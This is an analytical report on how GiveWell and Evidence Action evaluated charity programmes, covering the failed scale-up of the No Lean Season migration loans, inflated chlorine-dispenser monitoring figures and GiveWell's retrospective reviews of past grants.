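In 2008 economists offered small grants or loans to 1,292 households and compared them with about 600 others. VoxDev's *The path to scale* (2017), written by members of the programme's team, reports that the offers raised the share of households with a migrant from 36% to 58%. Families ate 550 to 700 more calories per person per day, roughly an extra meal. One and three years later, without a new offer, these households were still 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to send a migrant.

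An unpublished trial in 2013 failed to increase migration, perhaps because of strikes and political violence that year. A trial in 2014 reached 5,764 households. The researchers made offers to 14% of eligible households in some villages and 70% in others. Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale* that migration rose by 25 percentage points in the villages with fewer offers and 40 in those with more, so people may have been more willing to leave when their neighbours were going too.

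Good Ventures had given about $3 million since 2014 through a GiveWell scheme for developing future top charities. In November 2017, GiveWell announced that No Lean Season was the first programme to join its top charity list that way. GiveWell thought it was about five times as cost-effective as cash transfers. According to GiveWell's *Update on No Lean Season’s top charity status*, staff started from the best result, the 40 points from 2014, because the version tested then was most like the full programme. They multiplied that figure by 80% to allow for the weaker trials, which implies an expected rise of 32 points.

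The 80% was an educated guess, and it looks high given that one of the three trials found no effect. A simple average of 22, 0 and 40 would have been about 21 points. In GiveWell's defence, the researchers thought disruption as bad as 2013's would come only about once in ten years.

### The 2017 trial

When GiveWell made its recommendation, the next trial was already under way. The programme had grown from 16,268 households in 2016 to 158,155. The new trial included offers in 734 villages, compared with 68 in the 2008 trial and 95 in the 2014 trial.

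The researchers randomly chose 40 of the lender's 110 branches to offer loans. Around each, they picked a wedge of neighbouring villages where the lender would offer a loan to every eligible household. They left out one village in the middle of each wedge to see whether so much migration would affect people without offers, for example by using up the available jobs. They then surveyed about 20 households in each of a sample of villages, including some around branches that made no loans.

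The lender made over 40,000 loans, and migration hardly changed. *No Lean Season 2017 summary of results* (Bryan, Mobarak and colleagues, 2018) reports that about 32% of households sent a migrant in villages far from any loans, and about 1 percentage point more did so in villages with offers. The standard error was 3.6 points, so the true effect could plausibly have been from −6 to 8 points. That range is too wide to tell a small benefit from none, but all of it is far below 32 points. Mitchell and colleagues later estimated an effect of 6 points, with a standard error of 3, using slightly different months and adjusting for differences between households.

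The programme aimed to raise incomes, and migration was the means. The offer had to persuade someone to leave who would otherwise have stayed, and that person then had to find work and bring money home. Someone who was going anyway gained very little from a repayable loan of $18, so the later steps hardly mattered if the offers caused no extra migration. Researchers could also check for extra migration the following January, after a single season.

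The researchers also measured food and income and found no clear effect on either, but migration was the stronger test. If 22% of households had migrated because of the offer and each had gained 500 calories per person per day, the average gain across all households with offers would have been 110 calories. The researchers measured a gain of 17, with a standard error of 30. That is about three standard errors below what the early trials would predict, while the migration result is about six below. Migration was much better at showing that the program had failed than that it had worked, because if migration had risen, GiveWell would still have needed to know whether the migrants found work.

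Even this first step needed a control group. According to the lender's records, 91% of borrowers migrated in 2017, compared with 66% in 2008, so a manager with only those records would have thought the programme was improving. Some borrowers may have reported trips they never made, but even perfect records wouldn't show how many borrowers would have migrated without a loan.

### Why migration did not rise

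The researchers' preferred explanation is that the loans mostly went to people who already planned to migrate. Before the season, the team expected to find 72,000 eligible households. It assumed that a third would migrate anyway and another 22% would go if they had a loan, so it planned about 40,000 loans, enough for 56% of households. Staff then found about 150,000, but the team had already registered the number of loans with the government and couldn't raise it. *Lessons learned from a scaleup of a seasonal migration RCT in Bangladesh* (Bryan, Mobarak and colleagues, 2019) explains that there were now enough loans for only 27% of households, fewer than the third expected to migrate without one.

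Most loan officers had a personal target, and most met it almost exactly. People who have already planned a trip are easy to lend to, and Mushfiq Mobarak, the Yale economist behind the idea, suggested in NPR's *Why This Charity Isn't Afraid To Say It Failed* that they would be first in the queue for a loan.

The shortage of loans can't fully explain why migration rose so little. If the 40,000 loans had gone to both kinds of migrant in proportion to their numbers, the offers would still have raised migration by about 11 percentage points. For the increase to be only 1 point, the loans must have gone overwhelmingly to people who were leaving anyway. Borrowers did include an unusually high share of past migrants, which is consistent with this explanation. But the researchers thought of it only after seeing the results, and had not designed the trial to test it.

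Evidence Action had also loosened the eligibility rules, so 77% of households qualified instead of 49%. That doesn't seem to explain the small effect, which was just as small among households that met the old rules. Severe floods delayed the loans in some areas, but Mitchell and colleagues found little connection between rainfall and how villages responded.

Perhaps the early results were real but did not hold when the program expanded. The pilot villages might have been unusually receptive, or Rangpur might have changed as it grew richer. Mitchell and colleagues adjusted the 2008 results to match the households of 2018 and still predicted a rise of about 22 points, so the differences they could measure explain very little. They also found no sign that migrants were crowding each other out of jobs.

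### A second trial and an early closure

In November 2018, GiveWell and Evidence Action agreed to take the programme off the list. GiveWell now expected the programme to achieve 40% of the 2014 migration effect, down from 80%, which lowers the estimated cost-effectiveness from about 5x to 2.5x if nothing else changes. The new figure still implied a 16-point rise in migration, twice the top of the range from the 2017 trial, because GiveWell also gave weight to the earlier trials.

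Evidence Action stopped raising money but went ahead with another large trial. It dropped the loan targets, went back to the old eligibility rules and told officers to look for people who needed a loan to migrate. In the 2018 season the lender made nearly 90,000 loans.

In February 2019, according to GiveWell's *Evidence Action is shutting down No Lean Season*, programme staff told Evidence Action's leaders that the lender had reported problems with its government approval and said an official had asked for a bribe. Evidence Action ended the contract and hired outside investigators, who could not corroborate any bribe and got limited cooperation from the lender. Anonymous commenters on GiveWell's post, some apparently from inside the lender, disputed this account. One wrote that the lender had wanted to fight the demand in court and that Evidence Action dropped the lender three days later.

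That January, a truck had also fallen onto a shelter at a brick kiln and killed 13 people, five of them from households in the programme. Four of the five were aged 15 to 17, although the rules required migrants to be adults. Evidence Action says the accident did not drive its decision to close the programme.

Evidence Action announced the closure of No Lean Season in June 2019, before it had the results of the second trial. *We’re Shutting Down No Lean Season, Our Seasonal Migration Program* estimated that it might take one to two years to find a new partner and rebuild the program just to where it had been.

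Mitchell and colleagues report that the second trial's results depended heavily on the district. The table shows how much migration differed, in percentage points, from migration in villages around branches that made no loans. Standard errors are in brackets.

| 2018 season | Two original districts | Six new districts |
|---|---|---|
| Villages with loan offers | +12 (4) | −3 (3) |
| Villages without offers, in the middle of the wedge | +13 (6) | −9 (4) |
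| Other villages without offers near the same branch | +9 (5) | −7 (4) |

The 12 points in the original districts may not be a partial recovery, because migration was about as high in nearby villages where nobody got an offer. Mitchell and colleagues think migrants may have encouraged people in neighbouring villages to go too. The comparison villages may instead have been different from the start. Across all districts, 36% of households in the comparison villages had sent a migrant the year before, compared with 45% in villages that were about to get offers. The researchers adjusted for this, but the adjustment may not remove the whole difference.

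They also estimate that officers reached 76% of the regular migrants who would accept a loan, but only 49% of the people who wouldn't migrate without one. Since 49% of 22 points is about 11, this seems to explain the result in the original districts very well. However, they worked out the 49% from the same survey, assuming that the mix of households had not changed since 2008, so the close match isn't independent evidence. It also doesn't explain the new districts, where households remembered the offers in much the same pattern but the loans had no effect.

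### Whether the system worked

Many people treated the episode as a success for honest evaluation. Evidence Action quotes a Vox article that called its commitment to research and transparency a model for other non-profits, and Catherine Hollander of GiveWell told NPR that withdrawing from the 2018 list "makes us trust them more". Evidence Action deserves much of this praise, because it took part in a trial that could embarrass it, at a size few charities attempt, and stopped fundraising when the results were bad.

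The test also came before Evidence Action had spent most of the money. GiveWell's *Evidence Action's No Lean Season* (2018) puts spending at about $0.9 million in 2016 and $3.1 million in 2017, including some work in Indonesia. Much of that spending was unavoidable, because testing a programme at scale requires running it at scale. In June 2018 Evidence Action still held $15.5 million for No Lean Season, and it planned to spend only $0.8 million of this on the second trial.

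GiveWell's decision to recommend the programme in November 2017 is harder to defend. It knew that a much larger trial was under way, with results less than a year away. The lender had begun offering that season's loans in September, so the trial did not depend on the recommendation. Good Ventures gave $11.5 million because No Lean Season was now a top charity. Without that grant, Evidence Action would probably still have had about $4 million in June 2018, more than the whole programme had cost in 2017. Waiting for the results would therefore have done little harm even if they had been good. Instead, millions of dollars sat unspent until Evidence Action closed the programme. GiveWell then had what was left of its donors' money moved to Deworm the World, which it also recommended, so the main harm to donors was delay.

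Another funder, the Global Innovation Fund, had been more careful than GiveWell. Its *No Lean Season* describes a grant of about $2.6 million for at least 30,000 subsidies by the end of 2017, with growth towards 90,000 only if the trial went well. GiveWell could have recommended a grant with a similar condition.

Global Innovation Fund's *A review of five GIF investments focused on Randomised Control Trials* (2024) later concluded that the 2017 results were "not robust" because poor implementation might explain them. That is too harsh on the trial. It provided fairly clear evidence about the programme the lender actually delivered, which is what a donor would have been paying for in 2018, but much weaker evidence about whether the same loans could work if they were delivered better.

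The closure doesn't settle that question either. Evidence Action said explicitly that it was not claiming migration subsidies don't work, and it had chosen to continue after the bad results. When it later lost its partner, it decided that rebuilding was a worse use of its time than its other programmes.

The late results suggest this was the right choice. If GiveWell's 5x assumed a rise of 32 points, and costs and other benefits stayed the same, a 12-point rise would give about 1.9x and the 6-point average across all districts about 0.9x. The charities GiveWell had recommended on the margin in 2016 were at about 3x. A better-run programme might do well enough in the original districts, but it would face the same problem with its staff, because a lender can't see which borrowers would have stayed at home without the loan and so can't reward its officers for finding them.

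## Chlorine dispensers and faulty monitoring

No Lean Season failed at a step that outside researchers had measured against a control group. Evidence Action's much larger water programme, Dispensers for Safe Water, also failed, but Evidence Action measured the failing step itself, and its figures looked fine for years.

A dispenser is a tank of liquid chlorine next to a village well, pump or spring. People put a jerrycan under it, turn a valve to release one dose of chlorine, and fill the can with water. The water is safe to drink by the time they get home. Village volunteers, called promoters, look after the dispenser and encourage their neighbours to use it.

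In January 2022 GiveWell recommended a grant of up to $64.7 million, which Open Philanthropy paid. GiveWell's *Evidence Action's Dispensers for Safe Water program* describes a plan to spend about $39 million on installing 12,000 new dispensers each in Uganda and Malawi and maintaining them for four years, with a reserve for winding them down if GiveWell withdrew. Most of the rest was for 27,000 existing dispensers in Kenya, Uganda and Malawi. GiveWell estimated the whole grant's cost-effectiveness at 6x to 7x. Kenya, at roughly 4x, was below the funding bar, but staff there did work that the other two countries relied on. GiveWell also expected the grant to produce "high-quality monitoring and evaluation data" and counted this in its favour.

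### From the tank to fewer deaths

A dispenser saves lives only if it works and has chlorine in it, people collect their water there, they turn the valve, and chlorinated water keeps alive some children who would otherwise have died. GiveWell's figures for these steps came from very different places:

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Working dispensers | Evidence Action's visits to every water point |
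| Households using each water point | Lists from promoters |
| Share of households with chlorine in their water | Tests by Evidence Action's staff on a sample of households |
| Share who would treat their water anyway | Mainly household surveys |
| Child deaths without the programme | Modelled estimates for each area |
| Effect of chlorination on child deaths | A meta-analysis of trials |

Nobody measured child deaths around the dispensers, so GiveWell relied on a meta-analysis that pooled the results of five randomised trials of water treatment. By 2025 the pooled estimate was a 12% fall in deaths among children under five. GiveWell reduced this by a quarter, to 9%, because of doubts about the trials. It then adjusted for how much the programme increased water treatment compared with the trials, where the increase was 47 percentage points.

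In Uganda, for example, 56% of households had chlorine in their water according to routine tests, and GiveWell thought about 9% would have treated it anyway. That is also an increase of 47 percentage points, so the full 9% reduction in deaths would apply. If the tests were wrong and only 28% of households had chlorine, the increase would be 19 points and the reduction in deaths less than 4%. Halving the number of users would cut the benefit by about 60%, because the households that would have treated their water anyway must still be subtracted.

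### How the estimate fell

By the end of 2023 the programme seemed to be going almost exactly to plan. *Lookback*, GiveWell's September 2025 review of the grant, reports about 53,000 dispensers in operation, compared with 51,000 expected, at 92% of the projected cost. Evidence Action's staff had found chlorine in the water of 56% of households, close to the 55% GiveWell had predicted.

There was some reason to doubt this even before the expansion. J-PAL's *Community chlorine dispensers for better health* mentioned that use had dropped over time in some places, while Evidence Action kept reporting rates above 50%.

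The first clear warning came almost by accident, from a study of child deaths in western Kenya that GiveWell partly funded. The study was run by the Development Innovation Lab, a University of Chicago research group, and some of its villages had dispensers. Its researchers were finding much less chlorinated water than Evidence Action's staff were. In March 2024, they and Evidence Action shared a comparison of their data from 2019 to 2021. According to GiveWell's *Development Innovation Lab and Innovations for Poverty Action*, the researchers' data implied only 33% as many users as Evidence Action's in the villages that both had covered. But the two surveys differed in timing and method, and the pandemic might have affected the results, so nobody could be sure what the gap meant.

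Evidence Action then tested its monitoring method in 69 Kenyan villages. In late 2024, its staff monitored the villages as usual while independent surveyors tried to visit every household. Evidence Action's *We're reducing our chlorine dispenser program in Kenya* revises the number of users from 898,000 to 566,000, a fall of nearly 40%. Promoters had listed too few households, so 11% more people had access to a dispenser than Evidence Action had thought. But only about 24% of households were using chlorine, compared with an earlier estimate of 44%.

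Evidence Action warned that this figure was only directional, because the results varied with how surveyors collected the data. Erin Crossett, who leads GiveWell's water team, later said on GiveWell's podcast that use in the census was about 60% below the routine figure. The two organisations have not publicly reconciled these numbers.

In its September 2025 review, GiveWell accepted the 40% cut for Kenya and guessed a 25% cut for Uganda and Malawi, where it had no direct evidence of a problem. It had already reduced its estimate of users by 10% in 2022 in case the monitoring was too optimistic, so the estimate for the three countries fell by only about 20%, from 4.7 million to 3.7 million a year. The grant's estimated cost-effectiveness fell from 7x to 5x, and the estimate of deaths it averted in 2022 and 2023 fell from about 2,300 to 1,900. Part of the fall to 5x came from an accounting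 change that lowers the result by around 10%. GiveWell had originally spread the start-up costs over about 13 years, but now counted only costs and benefits within the grant period.

Meanwhile, GiveWell had paid about $926,000 for the Development Innovation Lab and Innovations for Poverty Action, which runs field surveys, to find out what was happening in Uganda and Malawi. They planned to survey around 5,100 households in 160 villages. As well as doing a census, they would have their own surveyors repeat Evidence Action's routine method in the same villages, to see whether the problem was the method or how Evidence Action's staff applied it.

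The result was much worse than GiveWell's guess. Evidence Action's *Following the evidence, even when it's hard* reports that about 70% fewer people had detectable chlorine in their water than the charity's monitoring had indicated. GiveWell put the number of users in the two countries at fewer than 2 million instead of 5 million. It estimated that a new grant there would have a cost-effectiveness of about 2x and decided not to make one.

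| Evidence | Users compared with routine monitoring | GiveWell's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Routine monitoring, with GiveWell's 2022 discount | −10% | 7x |
| Overlapping study in Kenya, 2019–21 data | −67% | |
| Survey of 69 Kenyan villages, 2024 | about −40% | |
| GiveWell's guess for Uganda and Malawi, September 2025 | −25% | 5x |
| Independent survey of Uganda and Malawi, 2025 | about −70% | about 2x for a renewal |

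Elie Hassenfeld, GiveWell's chief executive, said in a GiveWell webinar in June 2026 that roughly a sixth of people were using the dispensers, when GiveWell had expected half. If 9% would have treated their water anyway, the dispensers raised that share by only about 8 percentage points. By the rough calculation above, that would reduce child deaths by about 1.5% instead of 9%.

### Why a 25% cut was too small

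GiveWell chose 25% because it expected some of the Kenyan error to recur in Uganda and Malawi but had not seen it there. This meant trusting the routine figures in each country until someone disproved them there, even though Evidence Action used the same method in all three. If the method was the problem, the natural starting point for Uganda and Malawi was Kenya's 40%, with wide uncertainty in both directions.

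Even 40% would have been too low, partly because it reflected two errors in opposite directions. In Kenya, undercounting the people with access partly offset overcounting the people using chlorine. In Uganda and Malawi, Evidence Action had overestimated both access and chlorine use, and use among households with access was only about a third of what it had measured. The rough comparison from March 2024 was closest to the eventual result, although everyone had sensibly considered it too messy to rely on. It came from a different country and may have been close by luck.

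In GiveWell's defence, it called the 25% "extremely rough", said the new surveys could move the estimate in either direction and waited for them before deciding on a renewal, so the guess did little harm. The narrowness of some of the surrounding ranges is more worrying. GiveWell thought plausible values for the effect of chlorine on child deaths would put the grant between 4x and 6x, and plausible death rates would put it between 5x and 6x. GiveWell had not been able to measure those inputs, but the error that brought the estimate down to 2x was in a number that Evidence Action's staff had been measuring every three months.

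### How small biases tripled the number of users

The routine monitoring method looks careful as described in Evidence Action's *DSW 2023 Routine Monitoring Report* (2024). Each quarter, staff picked water points at random. At each one, a surveyor asked the promoter to list every household that used it, chose four with a list of random numbers, and tested a glass of drinking water from each. Evidence Action aimed for a 5% margin of error in each district over a full year.

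That margin only allows for chance differences between samples. If surveyors tend to visit keen users, the survey will overestimate chlorine use, and a bigger sample will narrow the margin without correcting the overestimate.

Evidence Action's surveyors probably visited households that were keener on the chlorine dispensers. They recorded the random selection on paper, so nobody could easily check afterwards whether they had gone to the right houses. If a family was out, the surveyor was supposed to make another random choice, but going next door was quicker, and surveyors had daily quotas. In this routine monitoring, 66% of households said they used the dispenser, compared with about 30% in the independent survey. Crossett takes the gap as a sign that the surveyors were talking to a more enthusiastic group. Some people may also have overstated their use out of politeness to the programme's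 own staff, which would produce the same gap.

The chlorine test was another problem. A surveyor adds a chemical that turns the water pink if it contains chlorine, then matches the shade by eye to a colour wheel. About 40% of the positive readings in the independent survey were 0.2 milligrams per litre, the faintest shade on the wheel. Crossett once wore a red shirt while following surveyors in India and found that its reflection made it hard to tell how pink the water was. In 2025, when Evidence Action began requiring surveyors to submit photographs of their tests, the share of households recorded as having chlorine fell by 20 percentage points.

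The surveyors reading the wheel worked for Evidence Action, alongside the staff running the programme, and wanted it to succeed. Hassenfeld said there was no fraud, and the error could have happened without it if surveyors gave the programme the benefit of the doubt when they were unsure about a glass of water. The 2023 monitoring report described these surveys as "independent of program operations", apparently because a separate team within Evidence Action carried them out. Evidence Action now says a lack of independence was the main failure.

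Crossett counts five or six such biases, which multiply, so each can be small and still contribute to a large total error. If six separate errors each inflate the number of users by 20%, the total is three times too high (1.2⁶ ≈ 3). The two best-documented errors might be enough on their own. One is the gap between 66% and 30%, a factor of 2.2. If the photographs brought the rate down from about 56% to 36%, the other is a factor of nearly 1.6, and the two together would inflate the result about 3.4 times. They probably overlap, since keener households are also more likely to have chlorine in their water, but an organisation could still get the answer this wrong without anyone making one outrageous mistake.

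To check Evidence Action's data, supervisors phoned 5–10% of the households, and analysts looked for odd patterns in locations, times and answers. Evidence Action said these checks "verified procedural quality rather than ensuring data reliability". They could show that a surveyor had visited a house and asked the questions, but not that it was the right house or that the water was really pink.

The two organisations explain the failure slightly differently. Evidence Action emphasises the design of its monitoring, while Julie Faller of GiveWell said in June that departures from the written protocol caused most of the gap. Both can be right, since the design relied on surveyors to follow steps that nobody could verify. Evidence Action could fix the problem by rewriting the protocol if staff had simply followed a bad one, but if they departed from a reasonable one, someone has to watch what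 they do.

### What an independent survey is worth

Evidence Action had practical reasons for doing the monitoring itself. It wanted new figures every quarter, and it expected outside firms to cost more without being much more accurate. Colour wheels also cost about 80% less than digital meters, and a census around all 50,000 dispensers would have been far too expensive.

An evaluator can check whether cheap monitoring is reliable without running a census everywhere. The independent survey cost about 1.4% of the $65 million grant. Hassenfeld said it was "obvious" in purely quantitative terms that GiveWell should pay for this kind of check, and that failing to see its value earlier was a mistake.

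The best time to do the survey would have been before the grant. Evidence Action already had 27,000 dispensers and was reporting on their use, and the Kenyan data from 2019 to 2021 suggest that its figures were already much too high. At the same price, a survey would have cost about 2.4% of what GiveWell was about to commit to expansion. It might have shown that Evidence Action should work out how to get people to use the existing dispensers before installing 24,000 more.

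GiveWell reviewed the monitoring protocol in 2022, and Evidence Action adopted some of its suggestions. But GiveWell couldn't tell from the protocol whether people in the field followed it. Crossett says the grant was reasonable given what GiveWell knew, but that its oversight of the monitoring fell short, because it knew that Evidence Action's own staff were making subjective readings. These two judgements are hard to separate fully, because the 7x estimate depended on the monitoring. If GiveWell should have been more sceptical of the monitoring, it should also have been less confident in the grant.

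GiveWell had less experience with water than with mosquito nets, where a surveyor can see whether a net is hanging over a bed. Hassenfeld also blames a shortage of staff, since commissioning a survey is a substantial project. GiveWell spent three to four weeks investigating this grant, which it considered short for one of that size and complexity.

Independent surveys have errors too. All the new surveyors used the same colour wheels, and some also carried digital meters. If half of their faintest positive readings were really clear water, the true number of users would be another fifth lower. Some households were due to be visited twice, and the first visit might have reminded them to add chlorine. But outside surveyors have no particular reason to read a test as positive, so their mistakes are less likely to consistently favour the programme.

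GiveWell's *Following the Data on Dispensers for Safe Water* says that it has changed its practice and that all its recent safe water grants include external surveys. Evidence Action now requires photographs, selects households digitally and is asking outside experts to review the monitoring of its other programmes. It thinks those programmes are at much less risk, because they mostly use outside data collectors or can check their figures against other records.

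### Leaving Malawi and part of Uganda

Evidence Action is closing all of its roughly 16,200 dispensers in Malawi over 24 months and keeping 55% of its programme in Uganda. It had already decided in 2025 to withdraw from 56% of its Kenyan programme. GiveWell had decided to stop funding the Kenyan programme in August 2024, before the 69-village survey, for a different reason. Its funding bar had risen, and the programme had never met even the old one.

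Evidence Action requires a programme to gain a year of healthy life for no more than $690, half the average GDP per person in the countries where it works. It estimates the cost at $1,061 in Malawi and $618 in the parts of Uganda it is keeping. GiveWell used the same survey and declined to fund the programme in either country because it estimated a renewal at 2x, far below its bar of 8x at the time. Evidence Action will use other donors' money instead.

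The Ugandan decision is close. Evidence Action expects about 470,000 people to use the dispensers, or 26% of the 1.8 million with access. If there are 10% fewer users and costs stay the same, the price rises to about $690. The surveyors planned for a margin of error of about 4 percentage points in Uganda, which is 15% of the expected 26%. The survey was precise enough to show that the old estimate was badly wrong, but not to show confidently whether the remaining programme is above or below $690.

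The survey also changed which country looked best. In 2022 GiveWell rated Malawi highest, at up to 8.6x. In September 2025 it still thought that, with hindsight, it should probably have limited the grant to Malawi and Uganda or looked at other places. Malawi is now the country Evidence Action is leaving completely. A uniform monitoring error would have lowered every estimate without changing the ranking, but GiveWell could not know whether the error was uniform until someone measured it.

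Evidence Action is continuing with in-line chlorination, which adds chlorine to piped water automatically. This avoids the most obvious difficulty with dispensers, that people have to turn a valve to use them. But Evidence Action used the same kind of monitoring for this programme in Uganda and Malawi, and preliminary results from the independent survey suggest that use there is also lower than the organisation thought.

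### What the surveys could not measure

Nobody has a good explanation for why so few people used the dispensers. About 30% of the dispensers sampled had no chlorine in them. Evidence Action first blamed its supply chain, then said in a correction on 27 March 2026 that mechanical faults and refilling problems might also have contributed. Empty dispensers don't fully explain the low use, since some families didn't use chlorine even when the dispenser was full. They may have disliked the taste or smell, or got out of the habit. It is also unclear whether use was high at first and then fell, or whether the original figures for Uganda and Malawi were always wrong.

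The effect on deaths is no better known than it was in 2022. In 2021, Michael Kremer, one of the economists behind the deworming trial, and his colleagues estimated that water treatment cuts child deaths by nearly 25%. GiveWell's estimate of 12% comes from a selection of the trials they used. Even 12% is much more than one would expect from a reduction in diarrhoea alone, and the range of uncertainty is wide. The Kenyan study that exposed the monitoring problem was meant to help answer this question, but it is too small to answer it alone. In 2025 GiveWell was considering a large new trial but didn't yet know whether it would be feasible.

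The estimate of 1,900 deaths averted in 2022 and 2023 is probably too high as well. GiveWell had assumed that 75% of the reported users in Uganda and Malawi were real, but the survey suggests 30%. If use was equally low in those earlier years, the estimate for the two countries should fall by at least another 60%.

GiveWell is still exploring chlorine programmes. It is considering an Evidence Action pilot in northern Nigeria, where child mortality is much higher, and has funded four small dispenser pilots by other organisations, three in Nigeria and one in Ethiopia. In June 2026 it also announced $5 million for the DIV Fund to look for new ways to improve water supplies. At the same cost per user, a programme rated at 2x would need to do four times as much good for each user to reach the 8x bar that GiveWell applied to the renewal, or three times as much to reach the 6x bar it adopted later.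 Higher child mortality might account for some of that increase, and Evidence Action is considering paying promoters to get more people to use the dispensers. External surveyors should be able to tell fairly quickly whether promoters increase use, but small pilots are very unlikely to show whether fewer children die.

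## Comparing past grants with their predictions

The dispenser estimate fell so far because outside surveyors tested people's water. Most of GiveWell's reviews of past grants, which it calls lookbacks, involve much less fieldwork. Two or three years after a grant, staff update its cost-effectiveness analysis with newer figures for costs, coverage and disease, and compare the result with the original estimate.

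GiveWell published its first two lookbacks in 2025. It had written about charities' performance and major failures before, but a staff member told a reader of its *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* that GiveWell had never formally evaluated its past grants. Hassenfeld thinks such systematic reviews are extremely rare among funders. One reason he gave at GiveWell's June 2026 webinar is that it is hard to gather and interpret information after a grant.

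### What newer figures can show

In the invented $1 million programme from earlier, a charity expected to avert 50 deaths by treating 50,000 children at $20 each and cutting their risk of dying by 10%. Two years later, its records show that it treated 100,000 children at $10 each, so a lookback would double the estimate to 100 deaths averted. But if the treatment really cuts the risk by only 5%, the programme averted 50 deaths, as predicted, and the lookback made the estimate less accurate. Reviewers couldn't discover this from the charity's records, because the 10% came from a trial elsewhere and they reused it.

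Cohen, whose team leads the lookbacks, said much the same about the real ones. GiveWell can check how many children enrolled and whether they stayed in the programme, update its research, and ask people locally about fraud, but none of this shows whether fewer children died. The "deaths averted" figure in a lookback is a second estimate, made with better information about some inputs and often no new information about others.

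### Two grants in Nigeria

The first two lookbacks covered child health programmes in Nigeria and had opposite results. New Incentives pays caregivers small sums to bring children for routine vaccinations. Helen Keller Intl supports government campaigns that give young children vitamin A.

| | New Incentives | Helen Keller Intl |
|---|---|---|
| Spending reviewed | $17 million | $5.5 million |
| Deaths averted, original estimate | 4,300 | 2,200 |
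| Deaths averted, new estimate | 7,900 | 450 |
| Original cost-effectiveness | 11x | 24x |
| New cost-effectiveness | 25x | 2x to 11x, depending on the state |

New Incentives did better than expected mainly because the cost of enrolling a child fell from about $40 to about $20. GiveWell's estimate of the programme's effect on each child hardly changed. At $40 per child, $17 million would enrol 425,000 children, so averting 4,300 deaths would mean about 10 per 1,000 children enrolled. At $20, the same money would enrol 850,000, so averting 7,900 deaths would mean about 9 per 1,000.

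GiveWell still took New Incentives' effect on vaccination from a randomised trial that ended in 2020, so there was little reason for its estimate to change. Since then the programme has grown from about 71,000 children a year to 1.5 million, and from under 100 clinics to nearly 6,000. According to the July 2025 version of GiveWell's lookback, 89% of enrolled infants still came back for a third dose of one of the main vaccines, the same as in the trial. That is reassuring about how well the programme ran, but it doesn't show how many infants would have come back without the money, just as the 91% migration rate among No Lean Season's borrowers doesn't show how many would have migrated without it. Vaccination rates in northern Nigeria were already rising, and GiveWell had no data from comparison areas.

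GiveWell attributed the lower cost to economies of scale, New Incentives' own savings and the naira's fall in value, but had not worked out how much each contributed. After inflation, the payments were worth only 77% of what they had been in the trial. If smaller payments persuade fewer parents to vaccinate their children, some of the saving came from making the programme less effective, and a lookback that counts the saving but keeps the trial's result will be too optimistic. GiveWell planned to check this with surveys of vaccination before and after New Incentives entered an area.

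Helen Keller's programme delivered about 11 million vitamin A supplements in its first two years, almost exactly as GiveWell had expected. But GiveWell now thinks the children needed them much less than it had predicted. In 2021, it assumed that 25% of Nigerian children were deficient in vitamin A and that only 5% would get supplements without Helen Keller. It now puts those figures at 14% and 45%.

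These two changes explain most of the fall from 2,200 deaths to 450. Of every 100 children who received vitamin A, GiveWell had counted 95 as benefiting from Helen Keller's support, and now counts 55. It also thinks each extra child benefits about 60% less, mostly because of the lower deficiency rate and partly because of new figures for measles and diarrhoea. Applying both reductions to the original 2,200 gives about 510 deaths.

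The old 5% was a rough guess that GiveWell used everywhere Helen Keller worked. GiveWell thinks it missed a chance to get a better estimate by surveying at least three of the states before the campaigns began. The new deficiency figure is also uncertain, because it comes from a 2021 national survey that measured deficiency in two ways and produced very different results, for reasons GiveWell doesn't fully understand. With the deficiency rate GiveWell used in 2021, its current model would rate the programme at 16x nationally instead of 9x, so another survey could bring the estimate back up considerably.

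Even the delivery figures are less certain than they look. Helen Keller's surveys found that in several rounds about 95% of children received vitamin A, but the people handing it out knew in advance which rounds surveyors would check. In several countries, its results also differed from those of the Demographic and Health Surveys, which are large national household surveys. Helen Keller has since begun to change its methods.

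### Choosing between states

When GiveWell made the vitamin A grant, it had one estimate for all of Nigeria and let Helen Keller choose the states. It later estimated each state separately and got 11x for Taraba, 8x for Adamawa, 3x for Akwa Ibom and Ebonyi, and 2x for Ekiti. Because of low estimates, Helen Keller left Akwa Ibom and Ekiti soon after starting there. The state governments were unhappy, and Helen Keller says coverage dropped immediately.

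GiveWell now says it would have made a smaller grant, and by its current estimates only Taraba and Adamawa would meet the 8x bar. But the highest of several noisy estimates is probably too high, a problem known as the optimizer's curse. If all five states were truly at 6x and each estimate had a standard error of 3, the highest estimate would average about 9.5x and the lowest about 2.5x, not far from the range GiveWell found. The states surely differ somewhat, but part of the gap between Taraba and Ekiti is probably noise. GiveWell plans to compare its state estimates with the views of Helen Keller and health ministries, and to be slower to leave places that fall just below the bar.

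### The error in the first lookbacks

GiveWell announced the two reviews on 9 July 2025. On 21 July it discovered that it had miscalculated New Incentives' cost per death averted. It had said that all its grants to the charity, which totaled over $120 million, had averted or would avert about 27,000 deaths. The corrected figure was about 45,000.

GiveWell also decided its original presentation had been misleading. Much of the $120 million was for children whom New Incentives had not yet enrolled, so the review of past results was partly a forecast. The corrected version covers only the first $17 million. Similar corrections to the vitamin A lookback made little difference.

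The mistake made GiveWell's grants look worse than they were, so self-interest is unlikely to explain it. New Incentives' staff read the page before publication and had more reason than most to notice that the figure was too low. The correction raised the estimate by two thirds, nearly as much in proportion as the rise from 4,300 to 7,900 that the lookback reported. GiveWell kept the old version online with a notice, so readers can see what changed. A second analyst might have caught the error by rebuilding the calculation before publication.

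### Measuring deaths in the Congo

GiveWell tried to measure the effect on deaths directly when it reviewed a 2023 grant to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys mosquito nets. The nets were for the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where campaigns reach the 26 provinces at different times. In 2023 and 2024, surveyors for the country's Demographic and Health Survey asked women about all their births and which of their children had died.

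A child born shortly before a net campaign may spend its earliest months under an old, torn net or none at all, while a child born in the same village shortly after the campaign has a new one from birth. Parents don't plan pregnancies around campaigns, and even the funders can't predict the dates well, so the timing works a little like random assignment and creates a natural experiment. Steven Brownstone, the GiveWell researcher who ran the analysis, compared children within the same province so that lasting differences between provinces would not distort the result. He said he couldn't have done the analysis in the time available without Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

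In April 2026 Brownstone said on GiveWell's podcast that nets reduced a child's risk of dying from any cause by 27%, with a 95% confidence interval of 8% to 32%. He may have misspoken, because a standard interval around 27% that starts at 8% would end at about 42%, not 32%. GiveWell said the result was close to what its model had predicted.

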